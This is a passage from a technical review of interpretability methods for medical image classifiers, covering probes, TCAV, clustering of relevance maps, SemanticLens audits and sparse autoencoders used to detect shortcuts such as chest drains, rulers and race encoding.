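| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 0.875 | 0.852 IDC, 0.801 Philips |

The AUROCs of the final probes differ by 0.028 between images with and without drains, far less than the 0.17 gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found for a DenseNet-121 on the same collection. These probes were also overconfident on all three tasks.

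On NIH-CXR14, confidence stayed low and flat through the early and middle blocks for all patients, with or without pneumothorax or a drain. From block 13 onward, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this pattern as a localised shortcut that emerges late, like Boland's squares.

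The resemblance is only weak evidence of a shortcut. Most of the separation is between patients with and without pneumothorax, and a genuine sign such as the lung edge would probably also become readable late in the network. The difference among patients without pneumothorax is more specific to drains, but confidence doesn't show which diagnosis a probe favours. A probe that gives a healthy patient a probability of 0.1 is as confident as one that gives 0.9. Boland's team could also compare their network with one trained on clean images, but no such version of MedCLIP exists. Finally, the probes may have learned the shortcut themselves. They were trained to predict pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, where drains and the diagnosis occur together, so they could have learned it from features that merely made drains easy to detect.

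The drain labels are another weakness. People had labelled the drains in images with pneumothorax, but a neural network labelled the other images. When the team looked at five images, three labelled "no drain" did contain one. Such errors mix the two groups, which makes a gap of 0.028 hard to interpret.

For pneumothorax on PadChest, confidence jumped as early as block 3, as it did with Boland's noise. This would fit a shortcut based on scanner differences. But the IDC subgroup had only four positive cases, so its curve is very uncertain. Its images also carry an "R" marker in the corner, a localised artefact. The AUROCs support some role for the scanner. The overall AUROC is higher than the AUROC for either scanner alone, which can happen only if the probe ranks pairs of patients from different scanners better than pairs from the same scanner. Since 78 of the 82 positive cases came from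 Philips machines, a probe that partly recognised the scanner would produce this result.

### Recorded race in medical images

Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it was at least 0.96 when the team tested a network trained on one collection on another. Networks for other types of image reached 0.96 on chest CT, 0.91 on hand X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

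The team then looked for an explanation but did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. No region of the image was essential, and networks could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. They still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

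These networks were trained to predict race, so the result shows what the images contain. Testing whether a disease model also encodes race requires a probe. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 to detect diseases in chest X-rays, froze it and trained a new head to predict race. The AUROC was 0.64 on X-rays from the same hospital and 0.62 on CheXpert. In the 2026 study of foundation models discussed earlier, Kim and colleagues obtained an average of 0.83 for distinguishing Black from White patients. The figures are not directly comparable, since Sutariya and Petersen used four racial groups, but broad training may well preserve more information about patients than training for a few diseases. Sutariya and Petersen also note that in earlier work by Glocker's group, disease models encoded race about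 as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so training on disease had apparently added little.

Later research has identified several possible carriers of the signal:

- **Acquisition.** *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes part of the signal to how staff take the image, including the patient's position. In the data of *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 76% of X-rays of White patients and 69% of those of Black patients were front-to-back views, which are common at the bedside. That difference alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.54, so other factors must contribute.
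- **Brightness.** Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the structure of each X-ray and kept only the number of pixels at each level of grey. According to Sutariya and Petersen, these counts were enough to identify race.
- **Tissue and artefacts outside the organ.** Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, trained a network on heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White people. Its accuracy was 0.959 on whole images, 0.913 with the heart blurred and 0.554, close to chance, on images cropped to the heart. Grad-CAM pointed mainly to fat under the skin and to artefacts such as faint echoes of the body's outline.

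Scanner and hospital differences cannot be the whole explanation. Lee's scans all came from one site, and Gichoya's networks still worked when all the training images came from a single hospital or type of equipment. But the signal is not universal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes heart ultrasound networks that predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but whose predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. Its experiments suggest the networks relied on known differences between the patient groups. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, and there is little reason to expect a single physical sign of it. A mixture of body composition, illness and imaging practice that varies between datasets seems more likely.

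Lee and colleagues also probed models that outline the heart, a task unrelated to race. A simple classifier recovered race from their activations with an accuracy of about 95%, whether the training scans came only from Black people, only from White people or from a mixture. A model can therefore encode race without having been able to learn an association between race and a label. Cropping the images can reduce such encoding. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs, the race AUROC on CheXpert fell from 0.62 to 0.59 and disease detection hardly changed. On X-rays from the training hospital, however, the race AUROC did not fall.

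### Concept directions and TCAV

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in the layer's activation space. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues named such directions concept activation vectors and used them to test trained networks. The user gathers images that show the concept, adds random images for contrast and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. In some cases, 30 images of a concept were enough to train the classifier.

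Projecting an image's activations onto the direction gives a concept score:

s = h · a(x)

Suppose a layer has two units and the direction for chest drains is (0.6, 0.8). An X-ray with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. One with activations (1, 0) scores 0.6, so it contains less of whatever the direction represents. Pahde and colleagues use these scores to rank the images in a dataset, so that people looking for an artefact can start with the images most likely to contain it.

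The concept score describes the image and says nothing about the prediction. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, adds the missing part. Let f be the portion of the network that turns this layer's activations into the disease score. The model's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along h:

sensitivity = ∇f(a(x)) · h

If the gradient for the first X-ray is (1, −0.5), its sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2, so a small step in the drain direction raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images that have a positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 pneumothorax images have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.9.

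The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. A concept scores 1 if it raises the prediction in every image, even if only slightly. At the last layer of a network with a linear head, the gradient points the same way for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

Even a random set of images yields a direction. The 2017 paper therefore recommends repeating the procedure with different random images for contrast, typically 500 times, and keeping a concept only if its TCAV scores consistently differ from 0.5. Medical studies may use fewer repetitions. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024), for example, used 20 contrast sets per concept.

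Kim and Wattenberg's team tested TCAV against a known answer by training networks on photographs with captions written into them and varying how often the captions were correct. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. When 50 people used attribution maps to judge the networks' reliance on the picture, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

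The team also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This could explain why the model often graded patients as 2 when they should have been 1. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

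### When a direction is misleading

A classifier learns the weights that best separate the two sets of images, and these weights may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difference to distractors, signals in the activations unrelated to the concept.

For example, suppose the first unit of a layer responds to drains plus the image's overall brightness, and the second responds to brightness alone. The classifier detects drains best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the brightness, so it learns a direction proportional to (1, −1). But adding a drain to an X-ray changes only the first unit, so the true direction is (1, 0).

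Now suppose the disease score depends only on the second unit, with a gradient of (0, 1), so drains have no effect on it. The sensitivity along (1, −1) is still −1, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that drains lower the score. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is 0, which is correct.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues propose pattern-based directions instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the calculation is a subtraction:

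h = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

If brightness is the same on average in both groups, it cancels out and leaves (1, 0). The team tested this on skin photographs with a planted timestamp, hand X-rays with altered brightness and synthetic pictures of birds. They could compare each image with and without the concept, so they knew the true direction. Pattern-based directions were closer to it than classifier-based ones at every layer tested. In the bird pictures, each species had one defining body part, which the networks had to use. Pattern-based TCAV scores showed this dependence fully in all three networks, while classifier-based scores did so in only one.

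Classifier-based directions are still better for deciding whether an image contains a concept. In the example, projecting onto (1, −1) isolates the drain, whereas projecting onto (1, 0) gives the drain plus the brightness. A probe and a sensitivity test may therefore need different directions for the same concept.

Neither kind separates concepts that occur together. If X-rays with drains are mostly taken at the bedside and are brighter on average, the subtraction leaves some of the brightness in the drain direction. Similarly, in the 2017 paper, a direction learned from pictures of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from pattern-based directions and tries to separate such concepts. A simpler precaution is to choose examples that differ as little as possible except in the concept.

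### From encoding to use

A model can encode an attribute in the same units it uses for diagnosis without using that attribute to make the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues describe this as one of three possible relations between two prediction tasks. The tasks may depend on different features, on the same features with different weights, or on features so closely correlated that solving one task also solves the other.

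Suppose the disease score is a₁ + a₂, while the difference a₁ − a₂ depends on the patient's sex. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers sex perfectly. But raising a₁ by 1 and lowering a₂ by 1 changes the probe's output without changing the disease score. Both units affect the score, but the information about sex in their difference does not. A probe cannot detect this because it learns its own weights without using those that compute the disease score.

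Researchers can test for use with several kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add an artefact to the image or remove it | Whether the whole model responds to it | The edit must look realistic and change nothing else |
| Shift the activations along a concept direction | Whether later layers respond to the direction | The direction may include distractors, and a large shift may produce unnatural activations |
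| Exchange activations between two images | Whether the information at that layer affects the output | The exchange may transfer other properties as well |
| Remove the direction from the activations | Whether the prediction depends on it | Other directions may carry the same information |

TCAV is the second intervention with an extremely small shift, so it can miss the same evidence as the input gradient. In the earlier example, where the score equals the larger of two kinds of evidence, TCAV would miss the drain whenever the evidence from the lung edge was stronger. A large enough shift along the drain direction would still raise the score.

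These tests also need a control, because damaging a layer can change a prediction regardless of which information is lost. In one check, Kim and colleagues compared erasing patient characteristics with erasing random directions.

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a chest drain is to edit the image, because a researcher can paste a drain in or paint over it. This isn't possible for race, because no one has isolated what carries it in the image, so researchers have to intervene on the activations instead. When Kim and colleagues removed the linear trace of race, the average AUROC for detecting findings fell by only 0.0015. But they retrained the head, so they measured whether a new head could detect findings without that trace. To learn whether a particular hospital's model relies on race, a researcher would have to remove the trace while keeping that model's own head, and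 see which patients' scores change.

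## Finding a model's strategies across a whole dataset

Probes and concept directions can only find shortcuts that someone has already thought of. To look for others, a researcher can compute an attribution map for every image in a dataset and search for recurring patterns. Thousands of maps may reduce to a few strategies, such as detecting the lung edge or the drain. Reading the maps one at a time is slow and can mislead, because the map for an image without the shortcut often looks sensible.

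### From single maps to clusters

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts attribution maps into groups, and applied it to classifiers of everyday photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One classifier recognised horses well, and its maps fell into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery, and the other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

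Using SpRAy, the team also found a shortcut they had missed when inspecting maps by hand. A second network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was usually plain blue for photographs taken against the sky.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in one class, usually with LRP. If the analysis mixes classes, the groups may simply reproduce the diagnoses.
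2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applied SpRAy to brain scans, reduced them to a resolution of 2 mm.
3. Measure how similar each map is to every other map.
4. Group the maps by spectral clustering.
5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what the images in each have in common and whether it is medically sound.

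For the third step, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula. The similarity of maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose four pneumothorax patients have maps that shrink to just two numbers:

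| Patient | Relevance on the lung edge | Relevance on the drain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With σ = 0.3, A and B have a similarity of 0.89, and so do C and D. B and C have a similarity of 0.02, and the remaining pairs are below 0.01.

Spectral clustering treats these similarities as the strengths of links between the maps and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It computes the matrix

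L = I − D⁻¹S

where S holds the similarities between different maps, D holds each map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues of L close to zero shows how many well-separated groups there are. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.03, 1.98 and 1.99, so there are two groups. The jump from 0.03 to 1.98 is called an eigengap. The eigenvectors that belong to the small eigenvalues give each map a new set of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can then assign the maps to groups. Here the second eigenvector has one sign for A and B and the opposite sign for C and D.

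Real maps rarely separate so neatly, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes the number of clusters as a critical decision. The paper extends SpRAy by plotting the new coordinates in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep similar points close together. A person can then look for groups by eye.

### Relevance inside the network

Two relevance maps of the input are similar only if their relevance falls in the same places. Comparing them works well for a source tag that always sits in the corner, but a ruler in a skin photograph can lie anywhere and at any angle. Researchers can avoid this problem by clustering latent relevances, the values that LRP assigns to hidden units as it propagates relevance back to the pixels. If a unit responds to rulers wherever they lie, it receives high relevance in every photograph where a ruler affects the prediction. Researchers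 often keep only each unit's highest relevance across all positions, which discards the location.

The result is harder to read because a group of images shares a list of unit numbers instead of a bright spot. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) shows what one of these units responds to in a particular image. It runs LRP backwards from the score, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of selected units and sets the rest to zero. In the invented pneumothorax network, the lung-edge unit contributes 1 to the treated patient's score and the drain unit contributes 2. Ordinary LRP mixes both contributions in one map. If CRP selects the drain unit, it passes back only the 2, so the map shows the evidence for the drain even where the tube crosses the lung edge.

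Relevance maximisation collects the images in which a unit had the highest relevance for a given class, so that a person can see what they have in common. The older method, activation maximisation, collects the images in which the unit was most active. Suppose a unit in a middle layer responds to any thin bright line. Activation maximisation might show ECG wires, which later layers ignore, while relevance maximisation for pneumothorax might show chest drains. In the last layer before a linear head, a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by its weight for the class, so both methods select the same images if that weight is positive.

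### Comparing cases and comparing units

Latent relevances form a table with one row per case and one column per unit. In this invented example, unit 1 responds to the lung edge and units 2 and 3 to the drain:

| Patient | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Untreated, second | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treated, first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Treated, second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

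SpRAy compares the rows and finds two groups of patients. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) also compare rows, but they describe the whole collection of cases with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds:

p(r) = Σₖ πₖ N(r; μₖ, Cₖ)

Here r is a row, πₖ is the share of cases in cloud k, μₖ is the cloud's centre and Cₖ describes its spread. The centre serves as a prototype because it gives the typical relevance of every unit for that strategy. A reader sees each prototype with some typical cases and the images that best illustrate its most relevant units. PCX describes both common and rare strategies, so a shortcut can appear even if it is common.

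A researcher can also compare the columns to group units that a model uses in similar ways. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two columns that rise and fall in exact proportion. Units 2 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while unit 1 has a similarity of 0.34 to either. The DORA method compares activations instead. It takes the images that activate each unit most strongly, records how strongly the other units respond to them, and treats two units as similar if their records match.

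### Tests on skin, endoscopy, X-ray and ECG data

Pahde and colleagues tried these methods on four medical datasets in a study extending Reveal to Revise, a 2023 procedure for finding and correcting shortcuts. Every dataset except the ECGs already contained artefacts. The team also inserted an artificial artefact into some training cases of one class in each dataset, so they knew exactly where that shortcut was.

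| Dataset | Size | Existing artefacts | Inserted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 | Plasters, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | 10,662 | Insertion tubes, mainly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays (subset) | 28,878 | Pacemakers, mainly in patients with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart |
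| PTB-XL, ECGs | 21,837 | None studied | Constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of cases of left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart wall) |

The models learned the inserted shortcuts. When the team added the artefact to every test image, the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 0.87 to 0.28 on skin lesions, from 0.97 to 0.60 on endoscopy and from 0.81 to 0.42 on X-rays. The ECG model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it predicted hypertrophy in 43% of the patients without it, up from almost none.

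For melanoma, clustering the input maps revealed the black circle, which always surrounds the lesion, but not the rulers. Images with rulers were scattered across the plot of input maps and formed a clear group only in the latent relevances of the third of the network's four blocks. Clustering the units also revealed the rulers, along with units for white hair and a bluish tint. In other classes, the team found groups of cases with plasters among ordinary moles, and with reflections and skin markers among cases of benign keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used exactly the same ruler units for melanoma and benign keratosis, so it did not use rulers simply as a sign of cancer.

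No method worked best for every artefact:

| Artefact and model | Clustering cases by latent relevance | Clustering units | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, VGG16 | Separate outlying group | Outlying units | No prototype of its own |
| Extra brightness, VGG16 | Separate outlying group | Nothing recognisable | One prototype |
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | Group, but not an outlier | Group, but not an outlier | One prototype |
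| Timestamp, ResNet50 | Separate outlying group | Related group of units | One prototype |
| Constant ECG signal, XResNet50 | Group, but not an outlier | Outlying units | One prototype, covering half the cases |

The brightness result shows why it helps to look at both cases and units. The bright X-rays stood out as a group, but no units did, and the example images for the relevant units did not make the brightness obvious. A slight difference in exposure is much harder to recognise in example images than a ruler. PCX had the opposite problem with the pacemaker. One unit seemed to respond to pacemakers and similar objects, but it was relevant to every prototype, so no single prototype represented the shortcut.

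PCX missed a shortcut that one model relied on heavily. Pahde and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on the endoscopy images, and its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when they added the timestamp to every test image. None of its prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp, and the differences between them looked clinically valid, so a reviewer who saw only the prototypes could have approved the model. PCX may have failed partly because the units that the team examined in this transformer can have negative as well as positive activations, so a high activation does not necessarily mean that a concept is present.

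### Retrieving the affected cases

Clustering usually finds only a few images with an artefact, but correcting a model often requires many more. Pahde and colleagues trained a concept direction on this small set and used the ranking described earlier to choose which images a person should check next. They could then correct the labels, retrain the direction and repeat the search.

To test the ranking, they compared concept directions with the best single unit in each layer, which they selected on separate validation images. They measured AUROC and average precision, which is high only if nearly all the images at the top of the list contain the artefact. Average precision matters more to the person checking the list when an artefact is rare. In the third block of the ResNet50, for example, the best unit for pacemakers had an excellent AUROC of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.20. The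 values of average precision for that block were:

| Artefact | Concept direction | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Extra brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Directions did better here because they can combine several units that each carry part of the signal, but single units did better in some cases. In the ResNet50's fourth block, a single unit retrieved pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the direction. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG16, the average precision for timestamps was 0.83 for a single unit and 0.43 for the direction. The choice of layer can matter even more. For pacemakers in the VGG16, the direction's average precision was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth.

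Some images with high scores but no artefact label turned out to contain a ruler, pacemaker or ink mark that earlier labelling had missed. The ranking can therefore help correct a dataset's labels, and the measured precision for existing artefacts is probably a little too low.

The team also used LRP to trace the concept score back to the pixels and mark the artefact in each image. For timestamps, the marked area matched the true one reasonably well, with an overlap of up to 68% of their combined area. For the black circle, the overlap never exceeded 16%, because the models responded to the circle's edge rather than the whole black region, which a person outlining the artefact by hand would have included.

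### Auditing a melanoma classifier with SemanticLens

Someone still has to look at every group of cases or units, and a large network has thousands of units. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, uses a second model, a CLIP-type vision-language model, to do much of this work.

To place a unit in this model's shared space for images and phrases, the software collects the images that activate the unit most strongly and uses CRP to crop each one to the part that matters. The CLIP model, F, turns each cropped image x into a list of numbers, and the average represents the unit:

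ϑₖ = average of F(x) over the example images of unit k

A user can now search the network by typing a phrase. The software compares the phrase's representation with that of every unit by cosine similarity and subtracts the unit's similarity to an empty phrase, which removes what the unit would share with any text. To audit a model, the user writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones, and each unit gets a score for each list:

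aₖ = max over concepts c in the list of [cos(ϑ_c, ϑₖ) − cos(ϑ_empty, ϑₖ)]

Suppose a unit's best match on the spurious list is "ruler", with a similarity of 0.30, and its best match on the valid list is "irregular border", with 0.18. Its similarity to the empty phrase is 0.20. Subtracting this from each match gives a spurious score of 0.10 and a valid score of −0.02, so the audit marks the unit as suspicious. A unit with no positive score on either list represents something the user did not expect, and a person should inspect it. In a classifier of everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues found units of this kind that used palm trees, watermarks and the presence of Indian people to help identify oxen.

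Relevance from CRP completes the audit, since a suspicious unit is harmless if the model makes no use of it.

The medical test concerned a VGG-16 that Dreyer and colleagues had trained on ISIC2019 to separate melanoma from all other lesions. They used a CLIP model specialised in skin images and represented each unit by 20 examples. Their valid concepts came mainly from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma:

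| Letter | Sign | Example phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | "asymmetric lesion", "irregular pigment network" |
| B | Border | "ragged border", "notched border" |
| C | Colour | "blue-white veil", "shades of tan" |
| D | Diameter | "large lesion", "larger than 6mm" |
| E | Evolving | "bleeding", "crusty surface" |

The researchers added phrases for benign lesions and other skin diseases, such as "regular border" and "cherry angioma". Their list of spurious features covered hair, plasters, rulers, ink, reflections, dark image corners and red skin.

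The network had learned several medically valid concepts. Some units matched the blue-white veil and irregular streaks, which suggest melanoma, and others matched the regular border of a benign lesion. But unit 403 matched a measurement scale bar, unit 508 a blue plaster and unit 272 red skin. For the model, red skin and blue plasters were strong evidence for "other", while scale bars counted slightly more towards melanoma. The test set contained no melanomas with plasters or red skin. If the training data had the same gap, training would have done little to teach the model that such a lesion could be malignant.

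### Pruning and retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs, pruning and retraining. To prune the model, they switched off the units they had labelled as spurious, 40 of the 512 in the layer before the output. This required no further training. To retrain it, they used the spurious units' example images to find and remove training images with artefacts, then trained the model again while pasting artefacts onto random images, so that a plaster or ruler no longer predicted the diagnosis.

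Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. To measure how much artefacts still affected the predictions, the team made poisoned test sets. They pasted rulers and plasters cut from real photographs onto clean ones, and laid a reddish tint over the whole image to imitate red skin. Retraining made the model much less sensitive to these artefacts, but pruning reduced their effect only slightly. With the red tint, the pruned model's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%.

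Clean accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether a repair had worked. Pruning may have failed because the other 472 units still received information about plasters and redness from earlier layers. Pruning also gives a network no chance to learn a better strategy. In the retraining experiment, the team trained and tested on the same kinds of artefact, so the result does not show that the new model would resist an artefact the audit had missed.

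The red tint made the model less accurate on those lesions, which is also a little strange. If the model treated red skin as evidence for "other", the tint should have made it more accurate. The tint covered the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it may have resembled a colour change that the model associated with melanoma. In that case, the test measured something broader than reliance on unit 272.

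### Limits of clustering and automatic labels

A search for outliers can miss the most important shortcut when that shortcut is common. The ECG artefact was present in half the training cases of hypertrophy, so relying on it was one of the model's main strategies and the affected cases did not stand out. Chest drains could cause the same problem, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set that Oakden-Rayner's team examined had one. The outliers there might well have been the untreated patients. PCX helps because it also shows common strategies, but someone still has to recognise the drain as a problem.

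An unusual strategy may be medically sound. For example, a rare form of melanoma can produce a small, distinct group of cases, and removing the units behind that strategy would make the model worse. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and medical experts work together to judge the groups.

Small groups are also easy to miss. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy for labelling images for later correction, under conditions meant to resemble medical research. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each of the rarest combinations of class and artefact. They found that SpRAy performed poorly with such severe imbalance and with complex features. In one non-medical task, a hair-colour classifier could use a person's sex as a shortcut. Sex is visible in many parts of a face, and the maps did not divide into clear groups.

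Errors in the attribution method also carry over into the clusters. In the earlier example, the score was either the evidence for a lung edge or the evidence for a drain, whichever was larger, and LRP could give the drain a relevance of zero. SpRAy would then have grouped that patient with those the model diagnosed from the lung edge, even though the drain alone would have given almost the same score.

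SemanticLens adds a further source of error, because its labels depend on what the CLIP model has learned. On everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP and obtained average label accuracy scores from 0.49 to 0.54, where higher is better. With the best of the three, leaving out the words "photograph of a" before each concept lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.50. The distinctions in dermatology can be much finer. In the melanoma audit, the list of spurious concepts included "redness of the skin", while the list of signs of other conditions included "vascular blush". If the CLIP model confuses the two, the audit may label a valid unit as spurious or a spurious one as valid. A labelling model trained on the same public skin images as the classifier could even have learned the same shortcuts.

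One label is not enough for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. The average of its example images falls somewhere between their meanings and may match no phrase well. Dreyer and colleagues measured how mixed each unit was by splitting its examples into two groups and comparing the groups' representations in DINOv2, a model that processes images but not text. Vision transformers and smaller convolutional networks were generally harder to interpret than larger convolutional networks. Penalizing activations during training, so that fewer units respond at once, made units clearer and less mixed. The melanoma classifier was trained this way, so it was probably easier to audit than an ordinary clinical model.

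## Decomposing activations into readable features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes units with several unrelated meanings partly to superposition. Because a network represents more concepts than it has units, it gives each concept a direction rather than its own unit, and the directions share units.

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. A lung edge produces the activations (1, 0), a drain (0, 1) and a pacemaker (0.6, 0.8). The pacemaker activates both units, so neither unit responds to only one feature. Later layers can still distinguish the three features if only one is present. But a faint lung edge of 0.6 beside a drain of 0.8 also gives (0.6, 0.8), the same activations as a pacemaker. Most features are absent from most inputs, so a network can still work with some ambiguity of this kind. Real layers also have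 hundreds or thousands of units, which leaves room for many feature directions that barely overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo this mixing. Researchers run many inputs through the finished clinical model, without changing it, and save the activations x at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to reproduce those activations from a small number of active features.

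The encoder computes how active each feature is:

z = max(0, Wₑ(x − b) + c)

The decoder rebuilds the activations from those features:

x̂ = W_d z + b

The weights Wₑ and W_d and the constants b and c all come from training. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activation of the features, and λ sets the balance between them.

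In the example, the dictionary would hold the directions of the lung edge, the drain and the pacemaker. The pacemaker feature can rebuild (0.6, 0.8) perfectly with an activation of 1. The other two features can also rebuild it perfectly, with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, but the penalty favours the pacemaker feature because 1 is less than their total of 1.4. An encoder can keep the drain feature off for a pacemaker by computing its activation as max(0, x₂ − 4x₁/3). The result is 1 for a drain but 0 for a pacemaker, because the subtraction cancels the second unit's response. If the X-ray actually shows a faint lung edge beside a drain, the autoencoder will wrongly report a pacemaker.

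The same penalty can merge features that often occur together. A clear lung edge and a clear drain add 2 to the penalty as separate features, but only about 1.4 as one feature with a direction halfway between theirs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an argument that this kind of penalty makes autoencoders learn common combinations instead of the underlying features. In an archive where most collapsed lungs have drains, the dictionary might contain a single feature for treated pneumothorax.

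Researchers can enforce sparsity in several ways:

| Rule | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Penalises the sum of activations, as above | Tends to make activations too small |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations for each input | Simple and complicated inputs get the same number of features |
| BatchTopK | Keeps k activations per input on average across a batch | Complicated inputs can have more features |
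| JumpReLU | Sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold | Separates whether a feature is present from how strong it is |

The strength of the penalty largely determines how many features there are to read. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on images of blood cells. They found about 2,900 features with a high average activation, but only 128 when they made the penalty ten times larger. More than half of the 49,152 features never became active.

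To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and ask a language model, or a vision-language model for images, what those inputs have in common. They then test the name by checking whether a model can use it to distinguish inputs that activate the feature from inputs that do not.

An accurate name shows what the feature encodes. To find out whether the clinical model uses it, researchers change the feature and let the remaining layers run. Ablation removes the feature's contribution and steering adds more of it:

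ablation: x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ

steering: x′ = x + αdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. Some studies instead change zⱼ and pass the whole reconstruction to the later layers, so reconstruction errors also affect the output.

### Features in scans, X-rays and cells

Studies of medical images generally find that these features are more readable than a network's own units, but the studies define readability differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. They trained autoencoders on the activations of BiomedParse, a biomedical image model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one, and used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights as a control.

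| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | BiomedParse, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
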